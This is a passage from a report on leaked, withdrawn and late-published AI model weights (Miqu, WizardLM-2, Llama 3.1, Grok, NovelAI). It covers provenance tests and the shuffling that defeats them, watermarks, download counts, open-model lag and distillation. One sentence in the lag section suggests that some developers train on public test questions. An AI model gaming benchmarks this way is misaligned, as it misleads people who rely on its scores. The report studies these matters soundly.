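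2. Pair each unit in the first model with one in the second so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired units have the same positions in both models.
4. Repeat for the other layers and combine the results.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, each unit in a five-unit layer should pair with the unit in the same position, so every d is zero and r is 1. For unrelated models, units 1 to 5 might pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The differences are then 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 26, and r = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

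The p-value is the probability of a match at least as good as the one observed if the models are independent. With five units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries, so it is weak evidence. A layer with 10,000 units gives far stronger evidence, because even a weak correlation of 0.1 would happen by chance less than once in 10²³ tries.

JosephusCheung's tool for comparing anime models gave a percentage but didn't show how high unrelated models might score. A p-value gives the probability that unrelated models would score at least as high. It also doesn't depend on what data the developers used, so two companies that train on the same web pages should not trigger a false alarm.

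### The results for Llama models and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues first tested 21 public models of known origin that use the 7-billion-parameter Llama design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. They then ran the test on four models with 70 billion parameters, including Miqu. The table gives some of the results.

| Model compared with Llama 2 of the same size | Known origin | p-value |
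|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Trained separately | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.1 | Made from LLaMA | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | Made from Llama 2 | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma 7B | Made from Code Llama, itself made from Llama 2 | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Trained separately | 0.571 |
| Miqu 70B | Made from Llama 2, according to Mensch | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The tiny figure is the smallest p-value the software could represent in the usual 64-bit format, and chance is not a serious explanation for a result like that.

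The test can distinguish Llama 2 from its predecessor, LLaMA. LMSYS built the early versions of Vicuna on LLaMA and version 1.5 on Llama 2, and only version 1.5 matches Llama 2. The test also traced Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

The Miqu result confirms the part of Mensch's account about Llama 2. The test worked even though every public copy of Miqu came from the quantised files. This is expected, because rounding changes each weight slightly without moving any units.

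The researchers also compared the models' behaviour by measuring how much their next-token predictions differed, but this was much less reliable. Code Llama, a programming model that Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the separately trained LLaMA did. Further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and unrelated models can behave alike if they have learned from similar text. The users who recognised Mistral's style in Miqu were right, but a different model trained on Mistral's answers could have had the same style.

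### What defeats these tests

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units. This takes no further training and doesn't change the model's answers, but the units' positions no longer match those in the original model, so the basic test doesn't detect the connection.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many current language models, each unit multiplies two numbers, each calculated from a separate table of weights. Anyone who shuffles the units has to reorder both tables in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each table, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree for related models however the units have been shuffled, but only by chance for unrelated ones.

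To try to fool the test, the researchers replaced this part of one layer in Vicuna 1.5 with a version twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test still linked every replacement to Llama 2. The second test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build a smaller model. Its scores behaved like p-values in the experiments, but there is no proof that they always will, and nobody can list every way to disguise a model's origin.

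Neither test can detect distillation. A model trained from its own random start on another model's answers is independent by definition, even if it copies the other's style perfectly. If Miqu had been distilled from Mistral Medium, as some users thought, comparing the two would have shown no link.

Nobody outside Mistral could have made that comparison, because it requires both sets of weights and Mistral Medium's were private. The test shows that Miqu shares an origin with Llama 2, but it cannot show that Mistral did the retraining. It also can't distinguish two fine-tunes of the same model from a model and its own fine-tune. Merging makes a model's origins even harder to trace, as it did with the models derived from NovelAI's. People still depend on dates, records and statements like Mensch's to answer these questions.

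### Watermarked copies

Putting a different watermark in each customer's copy could show whose copy leaked, which a provenance test cannot do. Mensch mentioned a watermark but did not explain what it was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had helped him find the leaker. He knew within about three days that a customer's employee was responsible, but he may have learned this from the customer rather than from the watermark. The watermark did not stop the employee from leaking the model, though the employee may not have known about it.

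Users in the thread under his comment wondered whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. Another user replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version, which fits Mensch's description of the leaked copy as both quantised and watermarked. If so, Mistral could have checked that the watermark survived quantisation, although further changes by users might still have damaged it.

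Many marking methods are fragile in this way. A developer typically trains the model to give strange answers to a few secret questions, and later asks a suspect model those questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2026) notes that such answers often disappear after fine-tuning or quantisation, and that someone running the model can easily spot and filter them. The paper's method instead trains the model to leave a faint statistical pattern throughout its answers on a whole subject or in one language, such as French. The owner can look for planted marks through an API, without access to the suspect model's weights, which is an advantage over provenance tests.

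### Microsoft's WizardLM-2

The team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing that developed WizardLM-2 released it in April 2024 and took it down a few hours later. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* dates the announcement to Monday 15 April, while the report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers* puts the release on Tuesday. The time difference between China and the United States might explain the discrepancy.

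Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, after tests for problems such as violent or disturbing material. The team had skipped this step. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, it said that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process", and promised to finish the missing toxicity test quickly.

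404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. The withdrawal also made the model more attractive to some people, who assumed it must be toxic.

OctoAI, a company that sold access to open models, kept WizardLM-2 on its service under another name and had a testing firm, Vijil, check it with 9,900 prompts meant to provoke harmful output such as insults, threats and sexual content. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the open Mistral model that Microsoft's team had fine-tuned to make it. OctoAI also reports 92.93 for an older Mistral chat model, but that figure looks like a mistake, because the model's nine category scores average 98.5 and the other two totals are averages of their category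 scores. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well on this test as an ordinary chat model of the time.

OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome this result, and toxicity tests are weak evidence about other dangers, such as help with crime. Still, the test suggests Microsoft withdrew a fairly harmless model. It also suggests the missing check would have delayed the release by days, since an outside firm completed a similar one within the same week.

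The withdrawal may have affected ordinary users most, as other models by the WizardLM team also disappeared from Hugging Face. All Global News' *Tencent Hires WizardLM Team from Microsoft AI* reports that Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, said the removed models together had over 100,000 downloads a month and that their removal had broken many open-source projects. He apologised and tried to reach the author and Microsoft. Wiggers' (2025) *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* reports that in May 2025 the team's leader announced that they had left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent.

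### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta officially released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). The largest version has 405 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest Llama 2. A copy seems to have appeared the day before the release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter sent on the release day, described it as "allegedly leaked" on Hugging Face and available through 4chan.

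There is little evidence of how this happened. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, says that someone apparently failed to make a Hugging Face page private in time, and that the page soon disappeared. It puts the size of the files at about 764 GB. At the usual 2 bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 GB, or 754 binary gigabytes, so that size is plausible for the real model. Benchmark scores, which can't be used to run the model, had also become public early, through a Microsoft page on GitHub according to Longport.

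Few people are likely to have gained much from the early copy. The download would have taken about 18 hours over a 100-megabit connection, most of the head start. Running the model at full precision would have taken at least ten data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. People mainly used the day to discuss the benchmark scores and whether the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The model was valuable at the time. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models that the research group was tracking when the model came out. It has since fallen to 169th of 248. Meta was about to give the model away, whereas a company trying to sell access to such a model would have suffered a serious loss from a leak a year before publication.

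### Microsoft's VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model, as a research project in 2025. On 5 September it disabled the project's GitHub page. Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples or numbers.

The page was active again by December, when Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages to a version for live speech. This version comes with ready-made voice files, and users who want a different voice have to contact the team. Microsoft says it does this partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes and partly to make speech start sooner. A model that accepts any short recording as a sample can imitate the speaker, so supplying only prepared voices removes the easiest way to copy someone's voice.

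The restriction does not affect people who saved the earlier files, including those whose behaviour caused the withdrawal. The newer version may still have reduced misuse by newcomers, who would normally start with the official page.

### Timing and the makers' plans

| Model | When it became public | How | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu | About 28 January 2024 | A customer's employee posted it | None known |
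| WizardLM-2 | 15 or 16 April 2024 | The developers skipped a required test | Withdrawn within hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | Possibly a page left public by mistake | One day later |
| VibeVoice | 2025 | Microsoft published it deliberately | Disabled on 5 September 2025 |

Meta released Llama 3.1 on the expected day, so the early copy had no visible effect. Mistral had moved on from Miqu before it leaked, and Mensch used the leak to advertise what was coming next. He may have responded mildly partly because the leak was good publicity, showing that even the company's old model came close to GPT-4 on one test.

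Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of its own rules, and it restricted VibeVoice's voices after people had misused the original. The copies did not prompt either decision, but they limited what the withdrawals could achieve. WizardLM-2 spread within a few hours, so a company that wants a safety test to affect who gets a model has to run the test before publishing the model.

Miqu remained useful for longer than the early copy of Llama 3.1 because Mistral offered no official version to replace it. People who had downloaded Llama 3.1 from 4chan could switch the next day to Meta's own files, which came with a licence and were certain to be authentic. Miqu's users had only the 5-bit leak and any models they could derive from it.

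## Companies that publish their older closed models

Some companies sell access to a model for months or years and then publish its weights. xAI has done this with two versions of its chatbot Grok, and NovelAI with two of its image models. In August 2025 Musk promised to publish another, Grok 3, in about six months, but xAI had still not released it by early December 2026. (OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 was different, since the company had never sold access to that model.)

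### Grok-1

xAI opened Grok to a small group of users in November 2023. On 11 March 2024 Musk announced that the model would go open source within a week, and xAI published the weights on 17 March. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been complaining that it had become "a closed-source, maximum-profit company", as Verdict reported. Publishing Grok let him show that his own company was different. The model was hardly old, because xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, only at the end of that month.

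Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters that uses two of its eight expert networks for each token. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024) called it the largest open model of this kind at the time. The files listed in xAI's *grok-1* total 318 GB, or about one byte per weight. They would nearly fill four 80 GB data-centre GPUs, leaving almost no memory for running the model.

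xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the weights as a raw checkpoint from October 2023, before any training in dialogue, so they were not those of the chatbot that people had been using. Like the original LLaMA, this version could only continue a text. xAI kept the chat version, the search tools and the training data private, but it released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

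The release attracted a lot of attention. By October 2025, xAI's GitHub project for Grok-1 had 50,500 stars, which work like bookmarks, and users had copied its code 8,400 times. Neither number measures how many people ran the model.

### Grok 2.5 and its licence

xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and published it a year later, about six weeks after launching Grok 4. systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* (2026) warns that Musk's name for the published model, Grok 2.5, doesn't prove that it is a separate design. xAI had given developers an updated Grok 2 in December 2024, and if that is the published version, the delay was eight months rather than twelve.

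This time xAI released a finished chat model, but on much stricter terms. The 4 November version of the licence (xAI, 2025) permits research, non-commercial use, and commercial use that follows the company's acceptable-use policy, so Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* isn't quite right to call it a non-commercial licence. It also forbids using the model or its answers to train any other general-purpose AI model. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes an AI engineer who noted the licence's "anti-competitive terms".

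The licence forbids people to train other models on Grok's output, but also states that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of output. A company that relied on the second statement might have to defend its reading in a court in Tarrant County, Texas, where the licence requires all disputes to be heard.

xAI can also revoke the licence, and a user who loses it must delete the model and everything made from it. xAI has no way of checking a stranger's hard drive, so this hardly matters to a hobbyist. A business with a product built on Grok 2.5 has more reason to worry. Apache 2.0 gives its users permanent permission as long as they keep to its terms, so a business using Grok-1 does not run this risk.

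### The promise to open Grok 3

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so Musk's promise that August implied publication around the model's first anniversary. Asked on X on 8 February 2026 whether xAI would make it openly available, he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as part of a pattern in which xAI opens each previous generation once the newer one is stable. Two releases are weak evidence of a pattern, and xAI never published Grok-1.5.

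On 15 May 2026 xAI retired the original Grok 3 from its API and redirected requests to Grok 4.3, according to systems-analysis.ru. Users still could not download the old model. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion in which people complained that a year had passed since the promise to open-source the model.

On 20 November Musk wrote, "We aren't serving open source models." Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) explains that he was responding to a report about Chinese models in Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX, which also owns xAI, had bought in August. He was not talking about Grok 3.

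xAI does not seem to have explained the delay. One possible reason is that Grok 3 has more in common with later products than Grok 2 had. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. If he meant the same weights, publishing Grok 3 would also give competitors the starting point for Grok 4. xAI retired the original Grok 4 from its API on the same day as Grok 3, though, so this would be a strong reason only if models still on sale share that base too.

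### NovelAI's two anime models

In August 2024 NovelAI published its first anime model, which an intruder had stolen in October 2022. By then the company was selling V3, built on a newer base model, so the old model no longer competed with its main product. The stolen copy had also been available for 22 months to anyone determined to find it.

NovelAI offers the weights "for research and personal use" under two licences that apply together, Stable Diffusion's CreativeML OpenRAIL-M and the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The Creative Commons licence lets people share and change the model if they credit NovelAI, don't use it commercially and put the same licence on whatever they make from it. Hobbyists can therefore now legally make and publish merges with this model, but not under OpenRAIL-M alone, which is how most merges of the stolen weights were labelled.

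The official release contains less than the stolen files. It has only the U-Net and the VAE, which converts to and from pixels. NovelAI left out the text-processing part to keep the download small, and tells users to copy it from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The hypernetworks are also missing. At 2 bytes per weight, the two published parts take roughly 2 GB, so an ordinary gaming card can run the model.

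NovelAI later published the second model, V2, under the same licences and with the same parts left out. V2 can generate images of about a million pixels, more than two and a half times the limit NovelAI used when training the first model. NovelAI also supplied V2 in an older file format for convenience, but warned that it had not checked whether that file was correct.

### Whether late publication spreads a model

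| Model | Launched | Weights published | Lag in months | Licence | Hardware for the published weights | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 | Apache 2.0 | More than 318 GB of GPU memory | 8,400 copies of the GitHub project by October 2025 |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 | xAI Community License | Eight GPUs with over 40 GB each | 7,813 downloads a month, August 2026 |
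| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Not by early December 2026 | Over 21 so far | None | Unknown | None |
| NovelAI anime V1 | October 2022 | August 2024 | 22 | OpenRAIL-M and CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | A gaming card | No figure |
| NovelAI anime V2 | 2023 | By May 2026 | Unclear | OpenRAIL-M and CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | A gaming card | 320 downloads a month, spring 2026 |

A closed model published a year after its release competes with the models other developers have published in the meantime. When Grok 2.5 came out, Beebom named four Chinese models as leading open models: Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. OpenAI had released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, earlier that month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If the gap was similar in 2025, a leading closed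 model published twelve months after its release would appear about eight months after open models of the same quality.

Monthly downloads of Grok 2.5 on Hugging Face rose from 2,233 in November 2025 to 7,813 the following August. Unsloth's *grok-2-GGUF*, a set of smaller, quantised versions, had 6,288 downloads in a month at the start of 2026. These numbers are small for a well-known chatbot. In November 2025, the community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about a thousand times as many downloads as Grok 2.5, though Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less than a hundredth of the size.

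Miqu, the language model that leaked from a Mistral customer, is a fairer comparison for Grok 2.5. Hugging Face lists 75 fine-tunes and merges made from a single conversion of Miqu. A year after its release, Grok 2.5 had seven fine-tunes and one merge, according to xAI's download page. Miqu had about a quarter as many parameters and was only four months old when it leaked. Hosting also matters for Grok 2.5 because it needs eight data-centre GPUs, but none of the hosting services connected to Hugging Face offered it in August 2026, although 92 users had asked for one.

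Even Cursor, which has the same owner as xAI, has used a newer open model from another company. Goodtech reports that Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

NovelAI's V2 had only about 320 downloads a month in spring 2026. Size and a lack of hosting services cannot explain the low figure, because the model runs on a home computer. It is also not known to have leaked, so people who wanted it had to wait for the official release. More people may have downloaded it in the first weeks, and some may have copies from other sites. But hobbyists already had SDXL-based models such as Animagine and Illustrious, which they could fine-tune and merge with each other.

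Grok-1 is the least clear case. xAI published it quickly, and nobody had yet released a larger open model of its type. However, anyone who wanted a chatbot had to train the raw model further, which was expensive for a model that size. Four months later, people could instead download Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest models of the time.

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 while it was still in heavy demand. The company launched it as a service on 17 July 2026 and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days later because it was short of computing power. Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, spreading it much further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot had published the weights by 28 July, according to 36Kr's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). xAI and NovelAI gave up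 this wider reach by waiting to publish their models until they had better ones to sell.

### Reasons for opening a retired model

Companies probably publish retired models partly for goodwill, since these models bring in little money and cost little to publish. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that Musk presented the release as a step towards greater openness. TechBriefly contrasted xAI's approach with that of Anthropic and OpenAI. The contrast is overstated for OpenAI, because gpt-oss was a new model released under much looser terms than Grok 2.5.

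Research and preservation are better reasons to publish old models, and they would justify publication even if only a few laboratories had the hardware to run them. A researcher who tested Grok 3 in 2025 and sends the same questions to the same API name today gets answers from Grok 4.3. Without the old weights, nobody outside xAI can check the original results or find out why the model behaved as it did.

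To study how an older service behaved, historians need the weights that people actually used. They can learn little from the raw Grok-1 about how the 2023 chatbot answered its users. Grok 2.5 is much closer to what people used, though search tools and hidden instructions also affected the service's answers. NovelAI's first model is closer still, because a user with the original prompt and settings can probably reproduce an old picture almost exactly.

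American politicians have recently added another reason to publish older models. According to Goodtech, a report by two House committees recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and starting a national initiative for open-weight models. Cursor told the committees it was considering phasing out its Chinese models but named no replacements. A retired American model could replace some of these if it were good enough, but Grok 3, which is nearly two years old, would be a poor substitute for current Chinese models.

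### Reasons against

Outlook Business brought up hateful and conspiratorial answers from earlier versions of Grok, which xAI had needed to fix. xAI cannot make such fixes in downloaded copies, and the licence for Grok 2.5 makes users responsible for their own filters and human oversight. Publishing an old model therefore carries a risk, but usually a small one. A person looking for a model to use without supervision in August 2025 could already choose a better one that needed less hardware. The risk would be greater if the old model had an unusual ability that newer open models lacked, so a company should still test it before release.

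The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger objection to publication. Published files reveal a model's design even if the maker explains nothing. A comparison of the two releases shows that xAI kept 64 layers and eight experts in Grok 2 and made the layers a third wider, but reduced total parameters. xAI has not published such details for Grok 3 or later models. The files reveal much less about how xAI trained the models, and the European Open Source AI Index lists no training code for Grok 2. A competitor can copy the design but would still have to work out the training data and method.

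Publication may also expose a company to lawsuits over its training data. On a hosted service, the maker can block answers that repeat a book and limit how many questions a user asks. An author with the weights can search for memorised passages without these restrictions. If a court decided that the weights contained copies of books, every download might count as another unauthorised copy.

xAI's licence for Grok 2.5 anticipates such claims. It makes users "solely responsible" for clearing any copyrights "included or embodied" in the model, limits xAI's total liability to $100, and ends if the user joins a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes a copyright or patent. These terms might discourage a publisher that uses Grok 2.5 from suing. They do nothing to stop an author who never accepted the licence.

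NovelAI risked less new scrutiny of its training data when it published the weights of its first model. It had said in 2022 that it trained the model on Danbooru, and artists had been able to examine the stolen weights for almost two years before the company published them.

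## How much leaks add to the supply of open models

Leaked models are a tiny part of what anyone can download today. Companies publish far more models on purpose, and the best of these are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. No leading closed language model is known to have leaked since LLaMA in 2023. However, rival companies may have transferred some of the closed models' abilities to their own open models by training them on the closed models' answers.

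### Downloads from Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's own download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts a user's downloads of a model at most once a day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Annotators examined 2,875 of the most popular models by hand. The rankings count only downloads in a model's first year, because a lot of software keeps fetching old models automatically without anyone using them.

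DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most downloaded new model in the year to August 2025, with 2.8 per cent of downloads. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4 per cent, and another copy, labelled as an archive, came fifth with 1.1 per cent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly three years old by the end of that period, but these copies counted as new because other people posted them after Runway deleted its own page for the model in August 2024. The model is the closest thing to a leak near the top of the ranking, though Runway probably had the right to publish it.

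In the same study's hand-checked sample, merged models accounted for 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. These figures include merges with no leaked weights, so merges containing NovelAI's stolen weights must have had a smaller share. But annotators may have missed some merges whose makers didn't describe them, and anime models also spread through Civitai, which the study doesn't cover.

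Unaffiliated individuals and online groups with no home country accounted for well over half of the downloads of new models in that last year. Much of their work is repackaging other people's models. Three groups that convert models into more convenient formats, often by quantising them, together had more than 22 per cent of downloads. Volunteers were doing this with LLaMA in March 2023 while Meta sent takedown notices, but most makers of open models now welcome the practice.

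Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them, mostly from established developers. By March 2026 they had counted 942 million downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models and 476 million of Meta's Llama models. They also list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, and all 70 were released by their own developers. This is limited evidence about leaks, because Lambert and Brand chose which models to track and might have left out a leaked one anyway.

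Qwen's share is much lower in the study by Longpre and colleagues, at 4.6 per cent of downloads of new models. They included image and speech models and credited repackaged versions of Qwen to whoever repackaged them. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a file, so a company whose software fetches a small Qwen model for each automatic test can add thousands of downloads by itself. Both ways of counting are defensible, but neither measures the number of users.

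### Tracing a model's family

Researchers usually find out what a model was made from by reading a label its uploader filled in. On Hugging Face, the uploader can name a "base model" and say whether the new one is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantised copy or an add-on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected these labels for 1.86 million models and drew family trees from them. One tree starts with a language model that IBM released deliberately and contains 147 models over five generations. The image model Flux, also released deliberately, had the most direct descendants.

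Lambert and Brand used the same labels to see which models developers build on. Llama was the base for 44 per cent of new derivatives in August 2024 but 11 per cent in February 2026, when Qwen had 69 per cent. They counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and a parent on their list.

The labels naming a model's parent work well when uploaders have nothing to hide. But someone who used a leaked file has a good reason to leave the field blank, and some makers of anime merges no longer knew what to write in it. A descendant without a label looks like an original model. Laufer and colleagues measured how much related models resemble each other, but they compared the models' descriptions rather than their weights, so their method would not reveal an unlabelled parent.

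They also found that licences tend to become looser from parent model to child. About 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent and child pairs had different licences, mostly changing from restrictive terms, such as Llama's, to permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the parent's conditions. People who put Stable Diffusion's licence on merges of NovelAI's stolen model were therefore behaving much like other uploaders, except that the others usually started from a model with a real licence.

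### What the counts miss

None of these studies cover torrents, which don't go through Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count for LLaMA or NovelAI's model. The studies also miss files copied from a friend's hard drive.

Longpre and colleagues also had data only for models that were still public when they collected it. Their data would therefore omit Runway's popular page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the copies of LLaMA that Hugging Face had removed at Meta's request. The study probably understates leaked and disputed models, especially in 2022 and 2023, when they mattered most.

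The missing downloads seem unlikely to matter much for later years. Shawn Presser assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA through his copy. Even if the real figure, including torrents, was half a million, it would be far below the 31.2 million downloads that Lambert and Brand count for just one small version of Llama 2. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 2 count includes many automatic downloads, while a person using a torrent needs to download the model only once. But Llama 2 also left people little reason to keep using the leaked model.

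In a lecture, Nathan Lambert gives a timeline of 18 key open-weight language models from February 2023 to August 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Only the first, LLaMA, was initially available to the general public solely through a leak, while the other 17 came from their makers. LLaMA was still important because so many people learned to run and adapt language models with it.

### Where the best open models come from

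Most of the best open models now come from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of them. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, since people who only want ChatGPT or Claude can go directly to the maker.

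American companies have moved both toward and away from open models. Meta, which had done more than any other large American company to make open weights normal, began to reconsider in 2025. Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* recounts reports from July that year that senior staff had discussed abandoning Behemoth, an unreleased open model, and building a closed one. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama.

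The break lasted about four months. In August Meta published a family of small models, Muse Glimmer, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In October it published a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But Meta still sells its best model, Muse Wonder, only as a closed service. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep that model closed.

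Amazon overtook Muse Spark Open on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) attributes the open release to the lukewarm reception of Amazon's earlier closed models and growing competition among open ones. A company whose closed model sells badly loses little by publishing the next one, and may gain users for its cloud business. Leaks played no obvious part in any of these decisions.

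### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

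The lag has stayed in roughly this range for more than two years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Most other measurements show open models lagging further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability, but on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, the best open model in October was six to seven months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a slightly older open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks, and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises.

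*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not published. One likely explanation is that some developers train on public test questions or very similar ones, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag.

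| Source | What it measured | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, American models | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

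The lag roughly limits what a leak could add. If somebody had posted the best closed model on the day it went on sale, the public would have had its abilities perhaps three to seven months earlier, depending on the task. People had the leaked LLaMA for about four and a half months before Llama 2 came out. A few months can matter a great deal for hacking, because defenders use the time to fix their software. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, and a leak of one of those would give the public a longer head start.

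### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, as Stanford did with Alpaca. The student learns to predict each answer one token at a time, as it would with any other text. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Customers of a closed service normally get only the text, but that is often enough to copy some of the model's abilities.

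DeepSeek showed how well the method can work when it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. According to DeepSeek's paper, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error. Lambert and Brand count 24.7 million downloads of the distilled version.

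This result is far better than what Berkeley researchers got in 2023, when they trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and it learned mainly the style. Two differences probably explain most of the improvement: DeepSeek's student model started from a much stronger base model, and its training examples showed how to work through a problem.

DeepSeek was using its own model as the teacher there. But OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In an exchange with reviewers for the journal Nature, DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models. The same may well be true of nearly every recent language model,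 which makes such accusations hard to settle from a model's answers alone.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on authors' books without asking them. That is a reasonable charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address whether the three companies did what Anthropic alleged.

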